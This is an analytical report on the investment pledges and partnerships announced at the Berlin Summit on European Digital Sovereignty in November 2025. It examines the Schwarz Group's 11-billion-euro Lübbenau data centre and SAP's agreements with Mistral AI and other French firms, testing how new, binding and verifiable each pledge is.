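# German and French company announcements at the Berlin summit on European digital sovereignty

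## The Berlin summit of 18 November 2025 and what companies were expected to announce

The German and French governments held the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The summit dealt with Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers, mostly American, for cloud computing, software, chips and artificial intelligence (AI). Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave the closing speeches. Companies published plans for investments and joint projects that day, and Merz thanked them for pledging more than 12 billion euros, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*.

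### Who called the summit, and why

The two governments announced the summit at the 25th Franco-German Council of Ministers, a joint meeting of their cabinets, in Toulon on 29 August 2025. The United States was threatening the EU over its digital rules at the time. Merz called those rules "an expression of European sovereignty" and said "we are not going to accept threats", according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*.

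The economic agenda from the same meeting, the Bundesregierung's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025), sets out the plan for the summit in item 18. The two governments undertook to invite the European Commission, other member states and business. They also wanted the summit to be a starting point for mobilising European investment, especially strategic programmes with private capital, and for aligning national and EU funds. The hosts were therefore looking for investment announcements from August onwards, and a company with a plan ready in the autumn had good reason to save it for 18 November.

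In a survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, 89 percent of German companies that buy digital goods or services from abroad considered themselves dependent on these imports. According to another Bitkom study, Europe's data centres had a capacity of 16 gigawatts in 2024, compared with 48 in the United States and 38 in China. Six days before the summit, Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, told a parliamentary committee that the German state spends hundreds of millions of euros a year on Microsoft licences. His remarks are in the Bundestag's transcript of the hearing, *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025).

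Berlin and Paris agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Jarzombek described the German approach as closer to the free market and the French one as closer to industrial policy. Heise's *European Digital Summit* reported the same difference at the summit. Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, wanted a European preference in public procurement and firm enforcement of the EU's laws on large platforms, while the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, emphasised lighter regulation and better infrastructure. Hallam and Jones (2025), in *Germany news*, reported that Merz said politicians could not create digital sovereignty through regulation or subsidies. That view leaves much to private investment, which helps to explain why the German government gave the company pledges such prominence.

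The summit took place at the Gasometer, a former gas holder on the EUREF campus, a business park in Berlin. Besides Merz, Macron and Wildberger, the Chancellery lists Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, and ministers from 23 EU member states. Germany and France later described the attendance slightly less precisely in a note to the other governments, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). According to the note, nearly all member states attended, "often at ministerial level", and there were more than 900 participants. The organisers had expected over 1,000.

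### What the German government led people to expect

Unnamed German government sources said before the summit that German and French companies would announce several cooperations and investments, including in computing infrastructure and quantum technology. The nearest dated agency report is an Agence France-Presse (AFP) preview, which the Jordanian site Ammon News published as *Merz, Macron to Push for European Digital 'Sovereignty'*. AFP expected "several announcements related to new digital initiatives" and named the heads of SAP and Mistral among the guests. The preview looks ahead to a meeting on "Tuesday" and quotes Wildberger from "Monday", so it dates from 17 or 18 November 2025.

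The government had promised less on the record. Jarzombek told the committee that the summit would focus very clearly on business, because solutions would only grow large enough if industry used them as well as the state. When Thomas Pauls, a member for the governing CDU/CSU, asked whether to hope for results on hardware, such as joint purchasing of chips or joint data centres, Jarzombek pointed to the EU's gigafactory initiative. As he remembered it, the initiative provides for five sites, each with 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers mostly use to train and run AI models. Twelve bids had come from Germany. But the initiative has its own competition for sites and would have gone ahead without the summit.

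The joint press release the German digital ministry (BMDS) issued the day before was no more specific. According to BMDS's *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025), the event offered business a forum to exchange views on "current and planned investments". The word "current" covers projects already under way, such as an 11-billion-euro data centre outside Berlin, where Wildberger attended the ground-breaking on 17 November.

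The fields named in the anonymous briefing match the official aims. The August agenda already included a promise to bring together the two countries' quantum computing communities, with a focus on software and industrial applications, and the Chancellery lists computer infrastructure, AI and quantum technology as areas where Europe should become more independent. The briefing may therefore have reflected specific deals or only the agenda, and readers could not have known which before the summit.

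Some copies of press reports on the summit carry dates from late May or early June 2026, when a database stored the text. Tech Europe's *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* is one example, and the signing it describes "on Tuesday" at the summit took place on 18 November 2025. There was no second Berlin summit under this name in 2026. The Franco-German Council of Ministers met in July 2026 in Brühl, near Cologne, and agreed on further technology cooperation, as dpa reported in *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026). Two later German events are also easy to confuse with the Berlin summit: the investment summit of October 2026, covered in Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026), and the national Digital Summit of early November 2026, covered in Euronews' *Merz* (2026). Pledges from those two events are counted separately from those made at the Berlin summit.

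### Companies on the stage and in the pavilions

The official programme, BMDS's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), consisted of speeches and panels of about half an hour and had no session for announcements. Six glass pavilions with exhibits stood outside the Gasometer. The table lists the main companies and organisations by field.

| Field | On the panels | In the exhibition |
|---|---|---|
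| Cloud, data centres and data exchange | Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits, OVHcloud, Scaleway | DATA4, Q.ANT, Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Gaia-X, Dawex |
| AI and software | SAP, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Orange | SAP, Mistral AI, Open Source Business Alliance |
| Quantum computing | Alice&Bob | Quandela, Pasqal |
| Robotics and defence | ARX Robotics | ARX Robotics, Helsing |
| Digital identity and payments | IN Groupe, German savings banks association | Wero |

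Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland. OVHcloud and Scaleway are French cloud providers. The cloud panel discussed sovereign cloud, the industry's term for rented computing and storage designed to keep data and operations under local law and control. SAP is Germany's largest software company. Its main product is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which organisations use to run their finances, purchasing and staff records. Mistral AI, from Paris, develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The three quantum computing companies in the table are all French.

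Some companies on the programme had investments or contracts to announce, while others came to debate or to show a prototype. Tech Europe reported that many of the announcements came from members of the EU AI Champions Initiative. The investment firm General Catalyst leads this alliance of European companies, which began in Paris in February 2025. Tech Europe also noted that companies announced extensions of existing partnerships as well as new projects, a difference that is easily lost when the announcements are added together.

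Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the American companies that dominate the cloud market, had no speakers on the programme. Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, still criticised the summit for avoiding sensitive topics such as the trade war and the AI bubble, and found few surprises in the political announcements.

Governments also made commitments to one another in Berlin on the EU Digital Identity Wallet (an app citizens can use to prove who they are), shared open-source software for public offices and a joint task force on digital sovereignty. These commitments do not count as company investment, although Heise mentioned the German-French work on the wallet in the same sentence as the Schwarz Group's data centre.

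### What the words mean

In this report, digital sovereignty means the ability of a state, company or citizen to choose and control the digital technology they rely on. At the opening, Wildberger similarly described having a real choice as the core of the matter. The German Chancellery's official explanation is quite different. It defines the term as removing bureaucratic hurdles, writing practical rules that promote innovation, and investing in competitiveness so that domestic suppliers can compete on equal terms, and it expressly says the term does not mean self-sufficiency. The member states' common text, the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, starts with states' ability to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, and also rejects isolation and protectionism. According to BMDS, Germany and France agreed on a more concrete definition, with criteria,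 in 2026.

Whether a project counts as a success depends on which definition is used. If a European company builds a large data centre in Germany and fills it with American chips, the project is clearly a success by the Chancellery's definition, because it strengthens a domestic supplier. If the test is control over the technology, the answer depends on who can cut off the chips, software or updates, and how quickly the owner could replace them.

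The terms for promises are just as imprecise. An investment pledge is a company's public statement that it will spend a stated sum, and it usually has no legal force. A partnership announcement is a public statement that two or more organisations will work together, and it may or may not include a sum. Press reports tend not to distinguish these from money already committed. Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* listed "significant financial backing" among the reasons the summit was important. AFP's report that day, which appeared as SpaceDaily's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025), was more careful, noting that Merz had given the total without further details.

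### Six questions for any announcement

These questions apply to a data centre as well as to a software partnership. Few press releases answer all of them.

1. Who pays? A company can spend its own cash, borrow, bring in investors or draw on public funds, and large projects often combine several of these. The August agenda called for private capital alongside national and EU money, so the sum in a headline may include some of each. Sometimes the state is a customer of the "investor". The journalist Markus Beckedahl made this complaint about the October 2026 investment summit: the government celebrated Nvidia, the American maker of GPUs, for its investments while spending public money on Nvidia's graphics cards (Beckedahl (2026), in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, calls it a gift to the guest).

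2. How much? It matters what the sum covers. For a data centre it may be the building alone, or the building with its chips, or years of running costs on top. Companies also describe data centres by their connected load, the electrical power a site can draw, in megawatts. This measures size but not cost, since the chips inside can cost more than everything around them. Many partnership announcements contain no sum at all.

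3. Over what period? Ten billion euros over ten years is a billion a year, and for a large group that may be routine spending. Without a period a pledge is hard to compare with anything, including the company's own accounts. A start date and an end date also give outsiders a day on which they can check.

4. Is the money new? Additional investment is spending that would not have happened, or that nobody had announced, without the event in question. Whether it would have happened anyway is rarely provable from outside, because only the company knows its earlier plans. Earlier announcements are easier to find. So is past spending: Beckedahl compared Amazon's promise of 16 billion euros for Germany in the coming year with what the company had spent there annually and found the two almost equal. The spending may still be real and useful in such a case, but the summit did not cause it. A ground-breaking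 on the eve of a summit points the same way, since the decision to build must have come earlier.

5. Is the promise binding? Between a press release and an order lie several steps, and a framework agreement is one of the later ones. It is a binding contract that fixes the scope, governance and financing under which later orders follow. The partnership between France, Germany, Mistral AI and SAP shows the gap. In the declaration that BMDS published, the partners planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 and to put selected uses into service in public administrations between 2026 and 2030. Until they signed, they had a timetable for a contract. And even a framework agreement need not oblige anyone to buy a particular quantity.

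6. What would show that the company kept it? Sonja Lemke, a member of parliament for Die Linke, put a version of this question to Jarzombek at the hearing of 12 November, asking how the government would measure whether the summit had strengthened digital sovereignty. He replied that one summit could not undo the developments of many years, and that the aim was a higher share of European products in the central markets. He offered no figure and no date. For a single promise the evidence can be more exact: a data centre drawing power from the grid, a signed contract, software in daily use at a named authority. Even full delivery leaves the question of dependence open. Before the summit, critics told AFP that the plan by Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom for an industrial AI hub in Germany had only highlighted the country's continued reliance on American technology.

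## The Schwarz Group data centre, other computing projects and quantum technology

On 17 November 2025, the day before the summit, the Schwarz Group broke ground on a data centre in Lübbenau, in the Spreewald about 100 kilometres southeast of Berlin. Schwarz Digits, the group's technology arm, put the cost at 11 billion euros, the largest single investment in its history (*Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau*, 2025). The investment is the largest announced in connection with the summit and, if Merz counted it, makes up most of his total of more than 12 billion euros. At the ceremony, Wildberger spoke of "a good start to a week" devoted to Germany's own technology and independence.

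### The site and its users

The 13-hectare plot once belonged to a lignite power station, according to the company. *Construction Underway on Huge German Data Center*, from the federal trade agency GTAI, describes it as a former coal mine. The site will have six buildings, which the company calls modules. Three should be running by the end of 2027, according to AFP's report from the ceremony, *Germany hopes new data centre can help bring ‘digital sovereignty’* (FOX 41 Yakima). Neither AFP nor the company gave a date for the other three. The finished site will have room for up to 100,000 GPUs, and STACKIT, the group's cloud provider, will operate it.

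Liquid running through the servers will carry off heat at up to 50 degrees Celsius. From 2028, the regional energy supplier, Süll, is to feed this heat into Lübbenau's district heating network. AFP reported that thousands of homes could use it.

Schwarz Digits promises to run the site entirely on green electricity "during regular operation". Solar panels on the campus will supply up to 520,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for a little over two and a half hours at a load of 200 megawatts, so nearly all the electricity has to come from the grid. At full load all year, Lübbenau would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours. The promise doesn't cover power cuts, when diesel generators take over. DATA Block II is the Schwarz company responsible for the building. Its *Antrag nach § 4 BImSchG* (2025), a permit application under Germany's pollution control law, covers 72 generators, twelve per module, plus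 a small one for the administration building. Barbara Engels of the Cologne Institute for Economic Research told AFP that the data centre would have "a huge ecological footprint" and questioned whether Germany could produce enough renewable electricity for such sites.

The group itself will be a major user. The data centre will process orders, payments and loyalty programmes for Lidl and Kaufland, which run about 14,200 stores in 32 countries, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Baltic News, *Massive new data centre to be built in Germany by Lidl parent firm*. Outside customers will be able to rent storage and computing power. According to AFP, the group also wants to train AI models there for itself, other companies and the public sector. None of these accounts names an outside customer that had reserved capacity in Lübbenau.

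Schwarz Digits has outside customers for its existing services. SAP and the football club Bayern Munich already used STACKIT before the summit, according to Techzine's *Lidl's parent company set to build 200MW German datacenter*. In July 2026, Deutsche Welle's *Germany's richest man takes on Big Tech* listed the Dutch government, several German ministries and the German Football Association among Schwarz Digits' clients and partners. But Schwarz Digits' total revenue is only about 2.2 billion euros a year, compared with 135 billion dollars for Amazon's cloud business alone in 2025. The company is building well ahead of its sales, as the Lübbenau investment equals five years of its current revenue.

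### What the 11 billion euros covers

Of the 11 billion euros, about 2.5 billion will go towards construction and about 8.5 billion towards IT infrastructure, according to dpa. The company did not break down the IT spending in its release. But most of the IT budget for an AI data centre usually goes on servers with GPUs, so the 11 billion almost certainly includes the chips.

The Schwarz Group's 11 billion euros comes to 110,000 euros for each of the 100,000 GPU places, of which 25,000 is for construction and 85,000 for equipment. By comparison, a centre in Munich costs 100,000 euros per GPU. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia presented that 1-billion-euro project in Berlin on 4 November 2025, two weeks before the summit, according to AFP's report in SpaceDaily, *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom unveil 1-bn-euro AI industrial hub* (2025). It has 10,000 GPUs, according to Van Rompaey's *Lidl owner Schwarz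 Group invests 11 billion euros in giant data centre* (2025).

The two results are close enough to make 11 billion euros a believable price for a full site, but they do not show that Schwarz will spend it. The Munich partners needed their chips at once because they planned to go live in the first quarter of 2026. Schwarz can fill the Lübbenau halls gradually, and "up to 100,000" chips is a maximum. If it installed only half that number at 85,000 euros each, the equipment would cost 4.25 billion euros and the whole project 6.75 billion. Schwarz would still have built the data centre it announced, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the difference unless it published its spending.

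The release also doesn't state the period over which the investment will be made. Its only completion date, the end of 2027, applies to the first construction phase, and it doesn't show how the 11 billion is divided between the phases, so a reliable annual figure can't be calculated. Dividing 11 billion by the two years to the end of 2027 would be wrong, because the sum covers all six modules and only three are due by then.

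The company told dpa that the project would receive no government funding. The Schwarz Group can probably afford this, as the project costs less than 7 percent of its annual revenue of more than 160 billion euros, although a retailer's profits are much smaller than its revenue.

The state of Brandenburg gave the town of Lübbenau 13.1 million euros in January 2025, partly to demolish old coal bunkers at the former power station, according to Staatskanzlei Brandenburg, the state premier's office. This grant brought the state's support for the project to almost 16 million euros. The money was for a 50-hectare area, and it is not clear whether the data centre's 13 hectares benefited. Even if they did, the grants equal about 0.15 percent of the 11 billion euros.

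EU subsidies could matter much more. In July 2025 the Schwarz Group was preparing to offer itself to the German government as lead developer of an AI gigafactory under the EU's 20-billion-euro programme, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supermarket Billionaire Wants to Build AI Gigafactory in Europe* (2025). AFP noted that Lübbenau's 100,000 GPUs would be enough to qualify, and Schwarz Digits presented the site as an example of what Germany could offer the programme. If the group later received a subsidy for Lübbenau, its statement about government funding would need correcting, and part of the 11 billion euros would be public money.

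### How large 200 megawatts is

German data centres have a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts, according to GTAI, so Lübbenau would add about 8 percent. It would increase AI computing power by a larger share. Deutsche Telekom expected the Munich centre to increase the computing power available for AI in Germany by about 50 percent. If the centre's 10,000 GPUs account for that increase, the country had the equivalent of roughly 20,000 at the time, and Lübbenau at full capacity would add five times that number. This estimate is rough because it relies on one company's claim about its own project and treats all GPUs as equal.

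By American standards the site is medium-sized. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in the United States, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers alone, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Lübbenau's 200 megawatts, which must also power the cooling, are about a fifth of that. When Schwarz broke ground, American companies were already building sites for more than a million GPUs, ten times as many as Lübbenau can hold. AFP also cited a Bitkom comparison in which the United States had ten times more computing capacity in 2024 than Germany is likely to have in 2030. Engels called the project "a step in the right direction" but said Germany was still far behind the United States and China.

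It is not quite clear how much of the site the 200 megawatts will supply. Schwarz Digits called this the "initial" connected load and said it could expand the data centre in two construction phases. That could mean 200 megawatts for the first three modules and more for the rest. But a year earlier, the company had given a figure of up to 200 megawatts for all six buildings.

The permit application supports the earlier version. At full power, the emergency generators for the six modules would burn fuel with a heat output of about 570 megawatts. Large diesel generators turn roughly 40 percent of this into electricity, which gives about 230 megawatts. According to the application, some of the generators are spares, so the six modules probably need about 200 megawatts in total, unless the company has since enlarged its plans.

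If that is right, power may limit the number of GPUs. Two hundred megawatts shared among 100,000 GPUs leaves 2 kilowatts for each, including its share of the server, network and cooling. AI servers on sale in 2025 needed roughly that much per GPU, and newer ones tend to need more. That would leave little power for the ordinary servers that handle supermarket orders and cloud storage, so the company would have to obtain a larger grid connection or install fewer GPUs than the maximum.

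### Plans from 2024

The company presented the project at a press conference in Lübbenau in December 2024, eleven months before the summit, according to DRC Discount Retail Consulting's article *Germany* (2024), dated 20 December. The plan already included the 13 hectares, the six buildings, the connected load of up to 200 megawatts, the use of waste heat and the target of late 2027. Techzine's article, which credits the regional broadcaster RBB with the original report, also came out before the ground-breaking.

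In December 2024 company representatives did not want to say how much the group was investing. The price was given at the ground-breaking, along with the figure of 100,000 GPUs, which does not appear in either of the earlier articles. The purpose was also described differently. DRC had described a place for the group's own data and that of its customers, in eastern Germany so that a hacker attack or natural disaster elsewhere would not stop operations. It had also linked the need for capacity to the group's agreement with Google Cloud. By November 2025 Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, was calling Lübbenau "a central anchor point for Europe's digital sovereignty".

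The application for the generators is dated 13 December 2024, and a cost statement from the following month puts the emergency power system alone at about 175 million euros. The applicant also asked for permission to start early on foundations and pipework for the first three modules, because this would speed up completion of the entire data centre. These steps suggest that the company was already committed to the project. On the day of the ceremony, AFP's reporter already saw cranes and a few concrete columns.

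In November 2025 the company therefore put a new figure, 11 billion euros, on an investment it had already planned. The project fails the test for additional investment because the company had chosen the site, size and completion date before Germany and France agreed to hold the summit. The summit may have influenced the date of the ceremony and perhaps the decision to disclose the cost.

DRC reported in 2024 that the group wanted to build the plant by the end of 2027, and Techzine expected it to be operational by 2027. The 2025 release applies the same deadline to only three modules. This could mean a delay, but the early-start request for exactly those three modules suggests that the company had always intended to build in stages and that the first reports left this out.

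### Progress since the ground-breaking

Journalists toured the building site on 18 August 2026, nine months after the ceremony. The shells of two modules were complete, according to a photo caption in Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum in Lübbenau* (2026). In its report on the tour, *Presseinformation zur Medienreise Lausitz* (2026), the regional development agency Wirtschaftsregion Lausitz still gave the investment as 11 billion euros and described it as private.

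With two of the three shells up and sixteen months left, the project could meet its deadline. But the shells don't include servers, and construction accounts for less than a quarter of the budget. Unless Schwarz Digits had paid for equipment in advance, it had spent only a small part of the 11 billion by then. To get power, the site also needs a substation, which has a different operator and requires a separate building permit, according to the application. The next solid evidence of progress would be a working grid connection, followed by an order for GPUs.

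The heating project has advanced from a plan to a contract. In 2024 the municipal utilities wanted to use the data centre's waste heat. The town and the company have since concluded an agreement on it, dpa-AFX reported on the day of the tour in *Neues Rechenzentrum soll Lübbenau mit Wärme versorgen* (2026). Nine days later, Schwarz Group's *Planned Multi-Billion-Euro Investment in Infrastructure and Digitalization* (2026) described contracts for a joint district heating concept as recently signed. Heating is a small part of the project financially, but the contracts bind the company to another party, which its announcement of the 11 billion euro investment did not.

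### A second site in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern

That August 2026 release was mainly about another data centre, in which the Schwarz Group wants to invest up to 5.6 billion euros by 2033. It would be in the north-eastern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, probably in an industrial park in Dummerstorf, near Rostock. The site would reach 240 megawatts by 2033 and could have a 1-gigawatt grid connection by 2045. The high-voltage grid is close by, the region produces a lot of wind power, and the cool climate makes cooling cheaper.

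The group acknowledged that the project was at an early stage. It still needed permits, had not settled the technical requirements for the chips, and had only a letter of intent with Rostock's public utility for the waste heat. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Geplanter Baustart für Dummerstorfer Rechenzentrum Ende 2027* (2026), published after about 200 residents had attended an information evening, reports that construction in Dummerstorf should start at the end of 2027. The first half of Schwarz's Lübbenau data centre was due to open at the same time.

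| | Lübbenau | Munich | Dummerstorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Schwarz Digits | Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia | Schwarz Group |
| Date of the announcement with a sum | 17 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Sum | 11 billion euros | 1 billion euros | up to 5.6 billion euros |
| GPUs | up to 100,000 | 10,000 | undecided |
| Sum per GPU place | 110,000 euros | 100,000 euros | – |
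| Connected load | about 200 MW | – | 240 MW |
| Sum per megawatt | 55 million euros | – | 23 million euros |
| Timetable | three of six modules by end of 2027 | launch in first quarter of 2026 | construction from end of 2027, 240 MW by 2033 |

Dummerstorf would have more power than Lübbenau for about half the money. Cheaper construction can hardly explain the difference. At Lübbenau's building cost of about 12.5 million euros per megawatt, the buildings in Dummerstorf would cost 3 billion, leaving 2.6 billion of the 5.6 billion for equipment. Filling 240 megawatts with AI servers at Lübbenau's prices would cost roughly 10 billion. Either the group is planning many fewer GPUs in Dummerstorf or the 5.6 billion does not include all of them. Adding the two sums would therefore combine figures that don't cover the same things.

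The state government welcomed the Schwarz Group's investment and is also a customer of the company through a partnership. By the end of 2026, the state planned to issue digital building permits on STACKIT and to start giving teachers workstations with openDesk, an open-source office package. Manuela Schwesig, the state's premier, said the aim was to become more independent of foreign providers.

The Schwarz Group and the state government announced the Dummerstorf data centre nine months after the Berlin summit, so it was not part of the summit. The plan makes the Lübbenau pledge more credible, since the group would be unlikely to plan a second large data centre if it regretted the first.

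### Deutsche Telekom, OVHcloud, Scaleway and DATA4

The partners in the Munich centre presented their plans, including the price, two weeks before the summit, in the same month. Two of them were also on the summit programme: Deutsche Telekom, which provides the centre's physical infrastructure, and SAP, which provides the software platforms. The engineering group Siemens, another partner, wants to offer customers such as Mercedes-Benz and BMW simulations for developing their cars. In its Lübbenau report, AFP mentioned another new German project that depends on an American company, Google, which leads it.

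Less information is available about OVHcloud, Scaleway, DATA4 (a French data centre operator) and Q.ANT (a German company that develops processors that calculate with light). The BMDS press release on the exhibition described the technology on show but mentioned no investment, customer or building project by any of them. However, the ministry published it the day before the summit, so it could not have covered unexpected announcements made there.

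It is therefore unclear whether any of these companies announced a new computing project in Berlin, but a very large one is unlikely. If Merz's total included Lübbenau, only a little over 1 billion euros remained for everyone else, roughly the price of another Munich centre. A company's place on a panel or in a pavilion should not count as an investment.

### Quantum technology

Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in a reasonable time. The technology is still largely experimental. The anonymous government briefing before the summit had mentioned the technology, so readers could expect at least one deal.

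Much less has been confirmed. Pasqal and Quandela had stands in the start-up pavilion, where BMDS says exhibitors showed prototypes. Pasqal's machines use individual atoms, and Quandela's use particles of light. BMDS named no buyer, joint project or sum for any quantum company.

No quantum deal from the summit is confirmed, so the advance statement remains unsupported on this point. It may still have been accurate, since a contract signed on 18 November would not appear in a press release from the 17th, and a small research partnership could easily have gone unnoticed beside an 11-billion-euro data centre. Alternatively, the sources may have been repeating the August agenda, which included a promise on quantum computing that the two governments can keep without company investment.

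The quantum computing companies on the programme were all French, so a Franco-German cooperation would have needed a German partner, such as a research centre buying a machine or a manufacturer testing one. Quantum technology adds no verifiable investment until a company names that partner and a sum.

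## The agreements between SAP and French technology companies

SAP announced partnerships with three French companies at the Berlin summit: Mistral AI, the cloud provider Bleu and the IT consultancy Capgemini. The French and German governments declared the same day that they wanted to partner with SAP and Mistral AI to bring AI into public offices. SAP and its partners did not name a sum for any of these agreements, whereas the Schwarz Group had stated the cost of its data centre.

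The agreements were also at different stages. SAP wrote in its press release, *SAP Joins Forces with France's AI Ecosystem* (2025), that Bleu and Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, had signed a commitment, that SAP and Capgemini would sign an agreement, and that SAP and Mistral AI were expanding their existing partnership.

| Partners | Status on 18 November 2025 | Sum named | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
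| SAP and Mistral AI | expansion of an existing partnership | none | integration of Mistral's products, choice of joint applications |
| France, Germany, SAP and Mistral AI | letter of intent | none | binding framework agreement, including governance and financing |
| Delos Cloud and Bleu | signed commitment to mutual assistance | none | what the help would consist of |
| SAP and Capgemini | plan to sign | none | the agreement itself |

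SAP also wrote that it was allocating more than 20 billion euros to sovereign cloud and AI. This is a separate plan, and SAP did not say how much of the money, if any, would go towards its work with the French companies.

### SAP and Mistral AI

Since 2024 SAP had let customers use leading AI models on infrastructure it operates, according to its question-and-answer page on the Mistral partnership. In Berlin, SAP and Mistral announced that SAP would offer Mistral's newest models and products on its platform. They would also develop industry-specific applications together and sell jointly where both saw an opportunity. They gave no contract length, minimum purchase or launch date. The EU AI Champions Initiative lists the same partnership among its eighteen partnerships, so adding that list to the companies' own announcements would count it twice.

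The two companies' products fit together in layers. Mistral's language models run on servers in data centres that SAP operates. The next layer up is AI Foundation, which connects a customer's programs to the models. It is part of SAP's Business Technology Platform, a set of tools for extending SAP's software and connecting it to other systems. SAP wants to build two Mistral products into AI Foundation: Mistral AI Studio, for developers who build and run AI applications, and Le Chat, a chatbot for everyone else. The top layer is the ERP software, which holds the customer's data.

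Suppose a finance officer in a ministry asks why a department has overspent. The application looks up the relevant entries in the ERP system and sends them with the question to the Mistral model through AI Foundation. The model then uses the entries to write an answer. Because the model runs on SAP's servers, neither the question nor the accounts have to go to Mistral or to an American cloud provider. Mistral supplies the language model, which can't draw on a ministry's invoices until somebody connects it to them, and SAP supplies the software that already holds the invoices and controls who may see them.

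The same set-up can run agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out several steps on their own. SAP and Mistral AI planned a special offer for public services and regulated industries, starting in Germany.

SAP called the combination "the first full sovereign AI stack for Europe", from the hardware to the user interface, though this description does not cover who makes the chips. SAP's customers also may not choose Mistral. By October 2026, SAP offered more than 70 models in Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026). SAP's chief financial officer, Dominik Asam, said clients regularly asked whether a model could send their data to an unsuitable destination. This concern helps Mistral, but SAP can also address it by hosting other companies' models on its own servers.

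The best-documented use so far is at Swiss Federal Railways, which is spending five years moving to new software, a change that affects 30,000 employees. SAP built a chatbot to answer their questions, using the model Mistral Large on SAP's own infrastructure, according to Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* (2026). If an employee asks how to submit an "SO", the chatbot expands the abbreviation to "sales order". It then searches training material, lists of common questions, recordings and screenshots, and the model writes an answer from the results. When the chatbot cannot answer, a human expert does, and the system stores the reply for the next person who asks.

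Mistral AI estimates that the chatbot cut repetitive support queries by 80 percent. The estimate is the supplier's own and covers only the queries a chatbot handles most easily. The project began with 1,000 pilot users before expanding to the other employees, so the figure probably comes from the pilot.

The chatbot shows that the technical arrangement works, but it is weak evidence that the companies have delivered what they announced in Berlin. SAP could host models this way before the summit, and Mistral AI's account from April 2026 mentions neither AI Studio nor Le Chat, the products SAP had promised to integrate. The railway's employees can also open the chatbot in Microsoft Teams, so the user interface is not always part of the European stack.

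In April, SAP was still building a second product, an agent based on Mistral's models that would draft accounting entries for goods and services that had arrived without an invoice. Accountants estimate these costs at the end of each month. The agent would start at set times, read the figures in the SAP system and interpret the customer's accounting rules to draft the entries. Mistral AI expected a test version "in the coming months". SAP also planned to automate purchasing, including the complicated procedures that public bodies have to follow.

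Finding customers may be harder than building the products, particularly in France. Few French-speaking SAP users were starting AI projects in their ERP systems in October 2026, according to LeMagIT's *SAP et l’IA* (2026). Users did not know SAP's AI products well, and SAP recognised that it had to change its message, its technical architecture and its business model. Joint selling could help with the message, but not much with the architecture or the business model.

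### The partnership planned with France and Germany

The two governments had larger plans for the same companies. In BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), they announced "their intention to establish a strategic public-private partnership". It was to have four parts:

- SAP and Mistral AI would supply a sovereign ERP platform with built-in AI that meets the requirements of French and German administrations.
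- AI would take over routine financial work, such as sorting invoices and carrying out audit checks.
- Digital agents would help officials to draft texts, check compliance, simulate scenarios and justify budgets. Other agents would help citizens to fill in forms and find out whether they qualify for a benefit or service.
- The partners would set up joint laboratories, train staff, and make sure that people can explain, audit and trace what the AI systems do.

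The parts vary greatly in difficulty. A tool that sorts invoices can start in one office, and a clerk can correct its mistakes. A failed changeover to a new ERP platform can leave suppliers and employees unpaid, and a common platform for two states would also have to follow two sets of budget and accounting rules. The main difficulty with agents that advise citizens is responsibility. If an agent wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, that person may never apply, and no official may notice. The promise in the fourth part to make decisions traceable therefore matters most for these agents.

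Hosting could delay the ERP platform in France. SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud services, includes protection against foreign laws. SAP's full range will not be available in SecNumCloud-qualified environments until 2029, according to LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026). French authorities that insist on the qualification could therefore use the full range only towards the end of the planned 2026–2030 deployment, although parts may be ready sooner.

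A Franco-German board, chaired by the responsible ministers from both countries, was to steer the work and coordinate the two companies' contributions. The governments called it an EDIC board, after the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form in which EU member states run a digital project together. Such a consortium needs at least three member states, so France and Germany would have had to find another member or attach the board to a larger consortium. They did not say which they would do. Other European suppliers could join the partnership later.

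The French ministers described the partnership in stronger terms than their German colleague. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, said "we are opening a new chapter". David Amiel, then responsible for the civil service and state reform, wanted to promote such products across Europe through public procurement. He said that over 80 percent of the digital tools "we rely on" were designed, operated or controlled outside Europe. Wildberger said that Germany wanted to rely on European products and would therefore "welcome the partnership between SAP and Mistral". He welcomed a partnership between two companies, while the French ministers spoke of one that included the states. This difference was easy to overlook in November 2025, but it anticipated the position the German government took eleven months later.

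### No framework agreement by December 2026

The four partners missed their mid-2026 deadline for signing the framework agreement. On 3 December 2026, the German parliament's news service summarized a government answer in Deutscher Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026). According to the answer, the German government had not concluded a binding framework agreement with Mistral and SAP, and had only signed a letter of intent in November 2025 to explore closer cooperation.

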